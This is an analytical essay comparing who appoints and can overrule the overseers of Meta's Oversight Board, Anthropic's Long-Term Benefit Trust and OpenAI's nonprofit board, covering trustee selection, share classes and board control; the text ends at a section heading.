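Meta appoints all the Oversight Board's trustees. The trust agreement, as amended in December 2025, allows up to six individual trustees and requires Meta to fill vacancies only if fewer than three are left. Meta cannot appoint a serving Board member as a trustee. It also designates the trustees' chair, whose vote breaks ties. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Oversight Board's trustees have no right to choose their own successors.

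A trustee first serves for two years and then for any number of three-year terms. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, with or without cause, in the last six months of each term. It can also do so in the first "sixtwelve (612) months" of each renewed term, according to the published agreement. This looks like an unfinished edit from six months to twelve. If twelve is correct, Meta can dismiss a renewed trustee at will for 18 months of each three-year term. The conformed agreement attached to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) gave Meta only a six-month window around the end of each term. So Meta seems to have gained more power to remove trustees since it stopped choosing the board's members.

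At other times Meta needs a reason. It can remove a trustee if any person has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement, in any jurisdiction, accusing the trustee of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain other wrongs, even if no charge or conviction has followed. The trustees can also remove a fellow trustee by majority vote. Each year every trustee must attest in writing to Meta that they have no conflicts of interest except any that Meta has agreed to.

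There is little sign that Meta has used these powers to get obedient trustees. The same six people were in office in August 2023 and June 2025. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* describes their careers. Kate O'Regan was a judge on South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post is a former dean of Yale Law School. Kristina Arriaga has campaigned for free speech and religious freedom, Cherine Chalaby chaired the body that coordinates internet domain names, and Marie Wieck was an executive at IBM. The chair, Stephen Neal, is a trial lawyer who also sits on the board of the chipmaker Nvidia. Most had substantial reputations before Meta appointed them and would presumably not want to lose those by obeying the company. But if they displease Meta, they could lose a post that pays $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation.

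Meta could not use the trustees to add a loyal member to the Board, because only the membership committee can propose candidates and the Board has to approve them. Meta could appoint trustees who would reject candidates it disliked, but it would first have to wait for vacancies or for the periods in which it can dismiss existing trustees. A run of unexplained rejections would also be hard to hide from the members who had voted for the candidates. Even if the trustees never rejected anyone, the committee might avoid proposing people it expected them to reject.

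Meta can also block changes to the rules. The trustees need its consent to amend the charter or the trust agreement. The managers need its consent to change the conflict-of-interest rules or the list of what disqualifies a person from membership, so Meta still has a veto over changes to who is eligible for a seat. Meta must not unreasonably withhold consent to changes in the bylaws, but the trust agreement's clauses on amending the charter and the agreement itself contain no such limit.

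Meta could make the trustees more independent without redesigning this arrangement. The trust agreement lets the company assign its powers to any person or organisation, for as long as it likes, or give them up permanently. For example, it could let a university appoint the trustees, and it would not need anyone's permission.

### Who pays

Meta's funding probably gives it more influence over the Board than any of its appointment rights. In 2019 Facebook committed $130 million, which it expected to last about six years, or two full member terms. The gift was irrevocable, so the company could not withdraw it after a ruling it disliked. Quartz reported that by May 2026 the Board had received more than $280 million from Meta and had funding through 2028.

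If the trustees think the Board needs more money, they can recommend an amount, but Meta can refuse. Meta can reduce or end funding for the whole Board, but it cannot use funding to punish one member, the way a company can drop an adviser it chose itself. Members who angered Meta with a ruling would put their colleagues' jobs at risk as well as their own.

In May 2026, a spokesperson said that the Board and Meta, the company whose decisions it reviews, were discussing the Board's future and how its model might change, but had not decided anything yet. If the Board takes on AI governance as a result of these talks, Meta will have had a say in what the Board oversees, regardless of who chooses its members.

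### Do the founding choices still matter?

A sceptic could argue that the handover changed very little, even though Meta no longer picks members. Facebook chose four co-chairs, who helped it choose 16 colleagues. Most of those 20 were still on the Board when it took over the search. If members favour candidates who resemble themselves, a possibility that research on other boards has examined, Facebook's preferences could continue to shape the Board long after the company stopped choosing members.

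The Board's public criticism of Meta is evidence against the idea that it chose compliant successors. In October 2026, the Board's co-chairs issued a public statement about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). They told Meta to make its election enforcement more transparent and consistent after a series of failures involving political accounts, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). No user appeal required them to issue the statement, and they did so in the same year as the talks about the Board's future.

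The Board has also issued more than 200 rulings on individual posts, but how often it overturned Meta is a poor measure of its independence. The Board selects its own cases, so it can concentrate on those in which Meta is likely to have made a mistake. Some of its rulings are "summary decisions", for which Meta has already admitted its error and reversed itself. Even a timid board could therefore overturn Meta often. Criticism that Meta did not ask for, on a subject as sensitive as elections, is better evidence of independence.

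The sceptic has a stronger case about insularity. Three of the first four co-chairs were legal academics. Aswad, who replaced one of them, is an expert in international human rights law, and the trustees who confirm new members include a constitutional law professor and a former constitutional judge. The Board is diverse in other ways. Its members speak more than 30 languages and include journalists and policymakers, according to the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members*. But lawyers from Bogotá and Stanford may well both see a disputed post as a conflict between rights, while an engineer might first ask why the software flagged it.

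Facebook's original screening may have made this worse. It excluded everyone who had ever worked for the company, which protected the Board from an obvious form of capture but also kept out most of the people who had built or run the moderation systems the Board would judge.

The last founding members must leave in 2029 under the nine-year limit, and their departure will show how much the founders themselves matter. Meta's funding commitment ends before then, so the Board will have to persuade Meta to fund it again while some of the members Facebook helped choose in 2020 may still be serving.

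## Who chooses the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic chose only the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, and they have already done so several times because four of the first five have left. Meta, by contrast, still appoints the trustees who oversee its Oversight Board.

### The first five trustees

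The documents for Anthropic's Series A funding round in 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of the Trust. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers test the design for weaknesses and considered whom to appoint. The company's directors spent a year looking for people of strong character who understood where AI was heading and how it might affect society.

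Neil Buddy Shah, who became chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, another global health charity. Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long worked on American security policy. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Zach Robinson was interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

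Shah had earlier been managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's governance. GiveWell and Effective Ventures both have close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Robinson later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. At least two of the five trustees therefore came from one fairly small community in which worry about advanced AI was already common. Recruiting from it was a natural way to find people who took the subject seriously, but it made the first group of trustees somewhat insular.

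### One-year terms and a duty to consult

The sitting trustees vote on who serves next, and each term lasts one year. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust, explain that the short terms make trustees re-evaluate each other frequently. By contrast, terms on the Oversight Board last three years and renewal is nearly automatic.

An annual vote makes it easy for trustees to drop a colleague who doesn't do the work, or for a majority to drop one who keeps disagreeing with them. There is no public sign that a majority has done this. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", which could mean that they chose to leave or that the other trustees chose not to keep them, but both praised the company's leaders as they left.

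Anthropic usually says that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with" the company. Morley and colleagues say more specifically that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. On a plain reading, the trustees could hear an objection from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and still appoint the candidate. The directors they must consult include those the trustees themselves elected, so the consultation isn't only with management.

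Anthropic's founders seem to be closely involved in choosing trustees. In a statement Anthropic published when Richard Fontaine joined in 2025, he mentioned his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team". Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela is the president. One or the other has publicly welcomed every later trustee. The conversations may be innocent, since anyone about to oversee a chief executive would want to meet him first. But a candidate might well withdraw after a cold reception, and then the trustees would never have to decide whether to overrule the founders. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees have ever appointed someone over the company's objection, or dropped someone because of one.

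### What the share filing added

The trust agreement contains the actual rules, but for years Anthropic did not publish it. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained about this, as did loops in early October 2026. The Trust has no duty to make public filings, loops noted, and the agreement might contain further rules on selecting trustees, though loops thought the stock market listing might bring the documents out. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the Trust's provisions as undisclosed.

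Sitting trustees would fill the Trust's open seat, a known rule repeated by 凤凰网 in relaying a TechCrunch story from the day after Anthropic's share filing of 26 October. That filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists the trustees' areas of expertise on its cover as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It also gives many new details about how directors win and lose their seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the new governance details, covers the founders' votes and a plan for staggered directors' terms, but not how trustees are appointed.

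The filing also came with 33 exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If the trust agreement is among them, it could settle several points that Anthropic and its lawyers left out of their public summaries. They did not explain whether a candidate needs a majority of all five seats or only of the trustees in office, or whether trustees vote on their own renewal. They also did not mention a limit on the number of terms, a deadline for filling a seat, or a way to remove a trustee mid-year. The Oversight Board's published bylaws cover most of these points.

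### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served since 2023. The table shows in brackets how many of the five seats were empty after each change. The reasons for the first two departures come from an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 (0) | December 2023 (1) | To avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
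| Paul Christiano | 2023 (0) | April 2024 (2) | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 (0) | January 2026 (2) | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 (0) | January 2026 (2) | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 (0) | Still serving, as chair | |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 (1) | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 (2) | August 2026 (2) | To become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
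| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 (1) | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 (1) | Still serving | |

Going by these dates, the Trust has not had all five trustees since December 2023. After Matheny and Christiano left, Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course", but only one new trustee arrived before 2026. Suitable people may be hard to find, because trustees can hold no equity in Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service. Matheny's resignation also shows that the people who know AI policy best may have jobs that conflict with the role. Even so, the trustees would probably have filled the seats faster if they had been given a deadline.

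Empty seats make each remaining vote count for more. From April 2024 until Fontaine joined, only three trustees could vote on new members. There were also only three before Bernanke's appointment and before Stubbs's. If a candidate needs a majority of those in office, two people could have decided either appointment.

### How many departures does it take to change the majority?

A hypothetical trust with five seats illustrates the effect of turnover. Three trustees want to be strict with the company and two prefer to defer to its managers. A new trustee needs votes from a majority of those in office, and each side votes only for people who agree with it.

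If a deferential trustee leaves, the strict trustees have three of the four remaining votes and appoint another strict trustee, which makes the split 4–1. If a strict trustee leaves instead, the split is 2–2 and neither side can fill the seat without the other. If a second strict trustee leaves during the deadlock, the two deferential trustees outvote the remaining strict one and can fill both empty seats, leaving one strict trustee and four deferential ones.

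So two departures are enough to end a 3–2 majority's control, provided that both come from the majority and nobody joins in between. In general, a majority of *m* loses control to a minority of *n* after *m* − *n* + 1 unreplaced departures from its own side, which means four departures for a 4–1 split. But a majority of four that replaces each member before the next one leaves keeps control however many members leave. For a narrow majority, the timing of departures can matter more than their number, so a slow search for replacements is risky.

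Annual terms let a majority consolidate its control faster. The three strict trustees can decline to renew the other two as their terms expire, without waiting for anyone to resign, while the minority has no equivalent power.

Real trustees don't vote in fixed camps, and a majority may want successors who differ from it. Anthropic's trustees seem to have chosen such successors. The original trustees became a minority in January 2026, when the third and fourth of the original five left together and Shah remained with two newer colleagues. Now three of the four trustees have served for less than two years. Shah is the only one who could have voted in every election since the first, so he is the main link between the current group and the directors who chose the original five.

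### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was a trustee for about seven months. When he joined the Trust in January 2026, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution, and planned to leave in July and return to Stanford to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. In August he left the Trust instead to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments worldwide. A spokesperson told Reuters that he reports to Daniela Amodei.

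Trustees elect a majority of the directors who supervise Anthropic's managers, and Cuéllar now works for one of those managers. The worry is that if trustees can expect similar offers, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody mentions a job. Trustees are barred from holding equity so that money will not sway them, but a well-paid job after leaving the trust could have much the same effect.

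Bernanke joined in July, when the only other trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. Cuéllar, who left to work for Anthropic about a month later, presumably helped choose him. If Cuéllar was already discussing the job, a prospective employee helped choose one of the company's overseers. Anthropic did not say in its announcement when the discussions began.

Anthropic would have had good reason to want to hire Cuéllar even if he had never been a trustee. He had worked in three presidential administrations and co-led California's working group on frontier AI. A 2025 study he co-led helped inform the state's AI safety law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. He also had a post waiting at Stanford, so he had little need of the company's goodwill. Nobody has identified a decision he skewed in Anthropic's favour, although this is weak evidence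 because the trustees don't publish their votes. He is also only one of five trustees who have left. Another, Matheny, resigned over conflicts of interest that had apparently not yet arisen, which suggests that at least some trustees have been careful to avoid them.

The move shows that a trustee can go straight into management, and later trustees will know this, though it does not prove that the company had captured the Trust.

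No waiting period seems to have applied. Anthropic didn't mention one, and it announced the resignation and the new job together. He could have started a few weeks after the announcement, but a year's wait would not fit the company's remarks about needing him at a "pivotal moment". By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company in the United States if the company's chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.

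A similar rule for trustees might deter mid-career candidates, because a one-year post would bar them from a major employer for another year, and the Trust already struggles to fill its seats. A less restrictive rule would require trustees to tell their fellow trustees as soon as they discuss a job with Anthropic, and to stop voting from then on. The trust agreement may already contain something like this, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers have described it in public.

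### A wider circle or a weaker tie to safety?

With Cuéllar gone, the trustees are a global health executive, a security expert, an economist and a physicist. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel Prize. Stubbs is best known for work showing that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

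The Trust never had many AI safety specialists, so the recent appointments are not a clear move away from them. Christiano was the only safety researcher among the first five trustees, and he left in April 2024. The trustees have since filled four vacancies without choosing another safety researcher, though Fontaine partly replaced the security knowledge lost when Matheny left.

On a favourable reading, the Trust now draws its trustees from beyond its original circle. Bernanke and Stubbs made their names in fields where Anthropic had no influence, and they have little need of its approval. The trustees' main power is to choose directors, which requires judgement about people and institutions more than skill in testing models. Some of the new trustees' expertise also bears directly on extreme risks. When Anthropic explained the Trust in 2023, one of its examples was ensuring that the company's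 security could withstand nation-states, a subject Fontaine is well placed to ask about. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, which few people had planned for.

Mowshowitz is less favourable. After reading the share filing, he wrote that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's other example in 2023 was that the trustees could make sure its leaders had reasons to evaluate new models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first. A trustee who didn't know what a good evaluation looks like would struggle to judge whether a director takes them seriously. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees have a broad right to request information and resources from Anthropic. If they relied on that right, however, much of their technical understanding would come from the company they oversee.

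The new appointments also match the company's needs rather closely. Anthropic had a difficult year with the US government, which blacklisted it at points, and two of the four people appointed since 2025 know Washington and foreign policy well. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said he would lend his insight to its economic research. That is useful to the company, but it makes him partly an adviser to the people he is supposed to check. The trustees may have noticed the same problems as the managers, or the consultation may carry more weight than the written rule implies.

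Both readings seem partly right because they address different worries. The Trust is probably less insular than it was in 2023, and it is less able to challenge the company on technical questions. The one open seat could go to a safety researcher, but none of the sitting trustees comes from that field. They would need help judging candidates, and the easiest people to ask work at Anthropic.

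## How do Anthropic's trustees choose directors, and who can overrule them?

Anthropic's trustees can elect and remove directors but have few other powers. Anthropic states in its share filing that they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026).

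Bilanz says the trustees can also block important decisions. According to loops, however, the charter in force in early October 2026 required Anthropic only to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Trustees who opposed a step would have to stop it through the directors they had elected, so their influence depends on how many directors they can choose in practice.

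### From one seat to four

Anthropic created the Class T share in 2023, at the close of a funding round, and only the Trust can hold it. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on general stockholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it also has no expiry date. The Trust held 1,000 of these shares until Anthropic combined them into one in September 2026.

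The trustees' right to elect directors would grow in stages, from one seat on a board of five to three. Under the 2023 charter, the last stage would take effect on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the directors determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

By November 2024 Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion, so the trustees may have been entitled to a majority by the summer of 2025. This is uncertain because the eight months began only when the directors made their determination. By that summer, the trustees had elected only two directors. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats, and the trustees have had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026).

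| Date | Change | Trust-appointed directors | All directors in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joins | 1 | 4 |
| 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joins | 3 | 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 | 7 |
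| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 6 |

Liddell is in this table because loops inferred, by elimination, that the Trust must have chosen him. Anthropic did not say who had.

Trust-appointed directors first held a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, more than a year before the final deadline. The majority ended less than seven weeks later, when Kreps left in May and the board went back to three Trust-appointed directors out of six. loops suggests that Kreps left presumably because of a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网, and Anthropic does not seem to have named anyone since.

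All four appointees have run large organisations or their finances, and none is an AI researcher. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his experience bringing more than 35 new medicines through development and approval in a heavily regulated industry. He and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. These directors don't make up for the trustees' own shortage of AI safety specialists, though experience with drug regulators may well transfer to AI.

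### The seven seats after the listing

Anthropic closed its public offering on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the founders' new voting rights took effect at the same time. Zinner, drawing on the final prospectus, reports that stockholders elect three of the seven directors by general vote and the Trust elects the other four.

| Director in late October 2026 | Who elects the seat after the listing |
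|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | General vote, with 50.1% held by the Class F share |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi, partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | General vote |
| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust |
| Empty since Kreps resigned | The Trust |

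Before the listing, investors who held preferred shares elected Razavi. Her seat now depends on the general vote, so the listing seems to have moved control of one seat from those investors to the founders.

The founders control the general vote through the Class F share, which belongs to an LLC whose members are the seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to Weinberg and Pau, the founders wanted the share because Anthropic had raised so much outside money that their combined holding had shrunk to a small minority, with Dario Amodei owning only about 2% of the company. The share was also meant to balance the Trust's powers. In the filing, Anthropic justified it by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

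Neither selling more stock to the public nor giving away their own shares dilutes the founders' 50.1%. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they would keep their say over the Class F share even if they gave away 98%. This makes it easier for them to donate, but it also separates their control almost completely from their financial stake.

The 50.1% does not apply to the Trust's seats. Even with every public stockholder's support, a founder would have no vote on whether Hastings stays. The trustees cannot vote on the three seats that the founders control.

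The founders can choose how to vote the Class F share only if a majority of them agree, currently four out of seven. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shares, the ordinary voting stock, so the Class A holders decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of Class A votes went to one candidate and 40% to another, the Class F votes would also be split 60–40.

Those holders include the founders, who own about 240 million Class A shares each and whose votes would count in the split. Dario Amodei would have some extra influence, because two irrevocable agreements described by Rijo let him vote the shares of two charities. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but could not vote, because their Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no vote on general matters.

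Four founders who together own well under a tenth of the company can fill three board seats, even if the other three founders object. They need the support of at least one more director to win a vote of the full board.

### The designated director

One of the trustees' four seats is held by a "designated" Class T director, according to 凤凰网, which relays a TechCrunch report on the October filing. When the trustees nominate someone for this seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The final prospectus kept a check of this kind, since Zinner notes that one of the Trust's seats requires additional approval.

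Employees vote through another new type of stock, Class E, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the co-founders. It carries no economic rights, and its holders can vote on only a few matters. An employee who goes to work for a rival loses the stock, according to Rijo. Without this rule, a competitor could gain a say over Anthropic's board by hiring a large group of the company's staff.

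The condition on the seventh seat matters because that seat can decide who has a majority. The trustees can fill three seats by themselves, and the founders can fill another three. The trustees can fill the seventh only if the committee accepts their choice or the employees support them against the committee. Without that condition, the trustees could fill four seats by themselves. Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust is fairly accurate about control of the board, but it seems to exaggerate what they can do about the three seats the trustees can fill by themselves.

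Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the committee, which decides whether there is a vote at all. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a nominating committee of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has the power to elect most of the board. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. The trustees' power to choose most of the directors has therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that can resist their choices.

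She is only one member of the committee, and she might approve every candidate the trustees propose. Boards usually appoint their own committees, so a firm majority of Trust-appointed directors could perhaps replace her. But whether there is such a majority may depend on who holds the designated seat.

The reports on the filing do not name the designated director. If the designated seat is the one Kreps vacated, the trustees' next appointment could be the first test of the rule.

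### How would the trustees replace a director the founders support?

Suppose Anthropic's board has to decide whether to delay a new model for three months of extra safety testing. The three directors elected by the founders want to release it now, and three directors appointed by the Trust want the delay. The seventh, a fictional director called Hale, was also appointed by the Trust, but she finds the founders more convincing, so the delay fails by four votes to three. The trustees think Hale has misjudged the risk and want to replace her.

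If Hale holds one of the three unconditional Class T seats, the trustees can remove her and elect someone who takes the risk more seriously. The founders may complain, but they have no vote, and the nominating committee and employees have no part in the decision. The board can then vote again and approve the delay by four to three.

If Hale is the designated director, the founders have a way to resist. The trustees try to remove her without alleging misconduct, the committee refuses to approve the removal, and the employees vote. If the employees side with the committee, Hale keeps her seat and Anthropic releases the model.

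If the employees side with the trustees, Hale leaves, but the trustees still don't have their majority. They have to nominate a successor, and the committee can refuse that person too and call another vote. Until someone fills the seat, the board has six members, who split three to three. Before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break such a tie. If that rule survived, he could release the model while the seat was still empty.

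The trustees may therefore have to win twice, and the founders only once. A long dispute would also help the founders, because three months would use up the whole proposed delay.

The trustees could try to avoid the committee's check by accusing Hale of misconduct, since the check covers only removals without cause. But voting for an early release is hardly misconduct, and she could challenge a false accusation in court. Even if they removed her, the committee could still refuse her successor.

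Both sides would have good reasons to avoid a vote. The founders would not want their own staff to reject them in public, and the trustees would not want to reveal that they lacked support inside the company. They might settle on a successor whom both could tolerate. The trustees might also anticipate the conflict when they first fill the designated seat, and choose someone the founders already like. In that case the check would have influenced the choice without a vote, and outsiders would see only a smooth appointment.

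### From a stockholder override to an 85% vote

The "failsafe" provisions of 2023 allowed a supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers. Anthropic said the required supermajority would rise as the trustees gained the right to elect more directors, because the company would by then have more experience with the arrangement and the stakes would be higher. It did not publish the percentages required.

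In 2024 critics argued that this might make the Trust powerless. If a few large investors could reach the threshold, they could rewrite the Trust whenever the trustees displeased them, and the trustees would know it. In one imagined scenario, an activist investor buys enough shares to cross the threshold, puts profit-seeking managers in charge and sells the shares after the price rises. The critics had no evidence that anyone planned this, but they complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked.

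They also worried that groups of stockholders could sue to enforce the trust agreement. This seems a smaller problem, because it should matter only if the trustees break the agreement. An investor who merely disagreed with their choice of director would have no case.

Shortly before the listing, loops examined Anthropic's charter and found that it gave stockholders no way to override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent, as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The Trust also seemed to be party to a private voting agreement, which might have restricted its choice of directors.

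Anthropic published the trust agreement, along with the founders' agreement, on 26 October as an exhibit to its share filing, according to Rijo's list of the documents. 凤凰网 reports that ordinary stockholders can end the Trust's role by an 85% vote, or the Trust can withdraw with the board's approval.

If ending the Trust takes 85% of the votes, the argument that the Trust is powerless largely fails. Holders of slightly more than 15% could save it, so an activist would have to win over or buy out nearly everyone. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, so even if the law gave their Class N shares a vote on the question, they would need the support of almost four-fifths of the remaining stock.

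It is less clear when stockholders could hold this vote. According to 凤凰网, it could happen after the founders' control has ended. If stockholders could hold it earlier and the Class F share counted, nobody could reach 85% without the founders, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote.

The Trust's role can also end without a stockholder vote if the trustees agree to give it up and the board approves. The trustees elect most of the directors, so trustees who had been captured or no longer believed in the Trust might meet little resistance from the board. The 85% rule, which protects the trustees from investors, would not prevent this.

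The founders would find it difficult to weaken the Trust by changing the charter. Delaware law normally requires the board to propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and gives a class of shares a separate vote on changes that would harm its special rights. The founders therefore cannot use their 50.1% alone to abolish the trustees' power to elect directors.

They would also struggle to add seats and fill them with allies. Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, so the number of Class T seats should grow if the board does. But an empty Class T seat counts towards that majority, so the wording did not help the trustees after Kreps left.

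### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share ends only if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, or if the founders choose to give it up ten years after the listing. They don't have to give it up then, so founders who stay could keep control for decades.

After that, the Class A holders would decide who holds the three seats outside the Trust's control. The board would also split into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once used such staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, since a buyer cannot replace all the directors in a single election. Most large American companies now elect every director annually.

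Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This is plausible, because thousands of scattered stockholders are less likely to act together than seven founders who have worked together for years. The designated seat could still limit the trustees' control if its special rules outlasted the Class F share.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or ends up with someone who does not share the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But this is a weak substitute for the Trust, because a public benefit corporation's balancing duty is hard to enforce.

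### Should anyone be able to overrule the trustees?

The case for a check on the trustees starts with their unusual freedom to choose their own successors, which they do by majority vote after giving the nominating committee advance notice. They also have no money at stake in the company, so if they elected incompetent directors, the stockholders would bear the losses and have almost no way to remove them.

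The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows what can go wrong with an independent board. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the deal left one in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried called the arrangement ill-considered, telling Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "they couldn’t easily be removed".

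Fried's example supports some check on an independent body, but it applies only partly to the Trust, which Anthropic set up because it expected profit and safety to conflict at times. If the trustees could act only when this cost the company nothing, they would serve little purpose. A good check would stop careless or captured trustees but leave others free to elect directors who would accept large losses for good reasons. Writing a rule that distinguishes these cases is difficult.

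Asking the employees is reasonable because they know far more about Anthropic's models than a physicist or former central banker who attends occasional meetings, and some of them work on safety every day. They might be among the first to notice if the trustees became too close to management or stopped paying attention. However, employees vote only when the committee objects to the trustees' decision. They cannot call a vote themselves if they think the trustees have chosen a director who is too soft on the company.

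Employees also have their own interests. Many own stock that would probably fall in value if the board held back a profitable model, and their managers work for the founders. They might side with a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. 凤凰网 suggests that Anthropic's rules make this kind of employee power a formal right.

A formal vote might still be better than none. OpenAI's employees directed their threat to leave at the whole board, whereas Anthropic's employees can reject one decision about one seat. Three of the trustees' directors would keep their seats whatever the result. But Anthropic's employees could still threaten to leave too, and a lost vote could be the start of a larger revolt.

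Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can block a decision when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. On a full board, the founders' three directors need support from a director the Trust elected to approve anything, while the trustees' three unconditional directors cannot block anything on their own. If the two groups disagreed, the designated director would decide. That director needs the trustees' nomination to get the seat and might need the support of the founders or the staff to keep it.

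This could produce a director whom everyone trusts, or one who has learned not to upset anybody. The better outcome might be more likely if only independent directors sat on the nominating committee. The committee could still refuse a reckless choice and ask the employees to decide, but no executive who answers to directors chosen by the trustees would help decide whether those directors keep their seats.

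## How does OpenAI's nonprofit board replace itself?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, like Anthropic's trustees, elect their own successors, and no stockholder, employee or public official has a vote. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of the sitting directors could also remove any fellow director. The outcome of a dispute at OpenAI therefore depends heavily on who is on the board when it starts, and in November 2023 the board was unusually small.

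### How nine directors became six

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Three worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. The other three had left by the summer. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had investments in other AI companies that might conflict with the role. Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies, left at about the same time, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, ran for president.

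After three of the board's nine directors left, the remaining six reportedly could not agree on replacements, so the seats stayed empty. Employees now held three of the six seats, and the outsiders could no longer outvote them. But a majority now took four votes rather than five, so the three remaining outsiders needed to win over only one employee. Two of those outsiders, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, as did some of Anthropic's first trustees, so the vacancies probably made the board more insular.

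### Four votes against the chief executive

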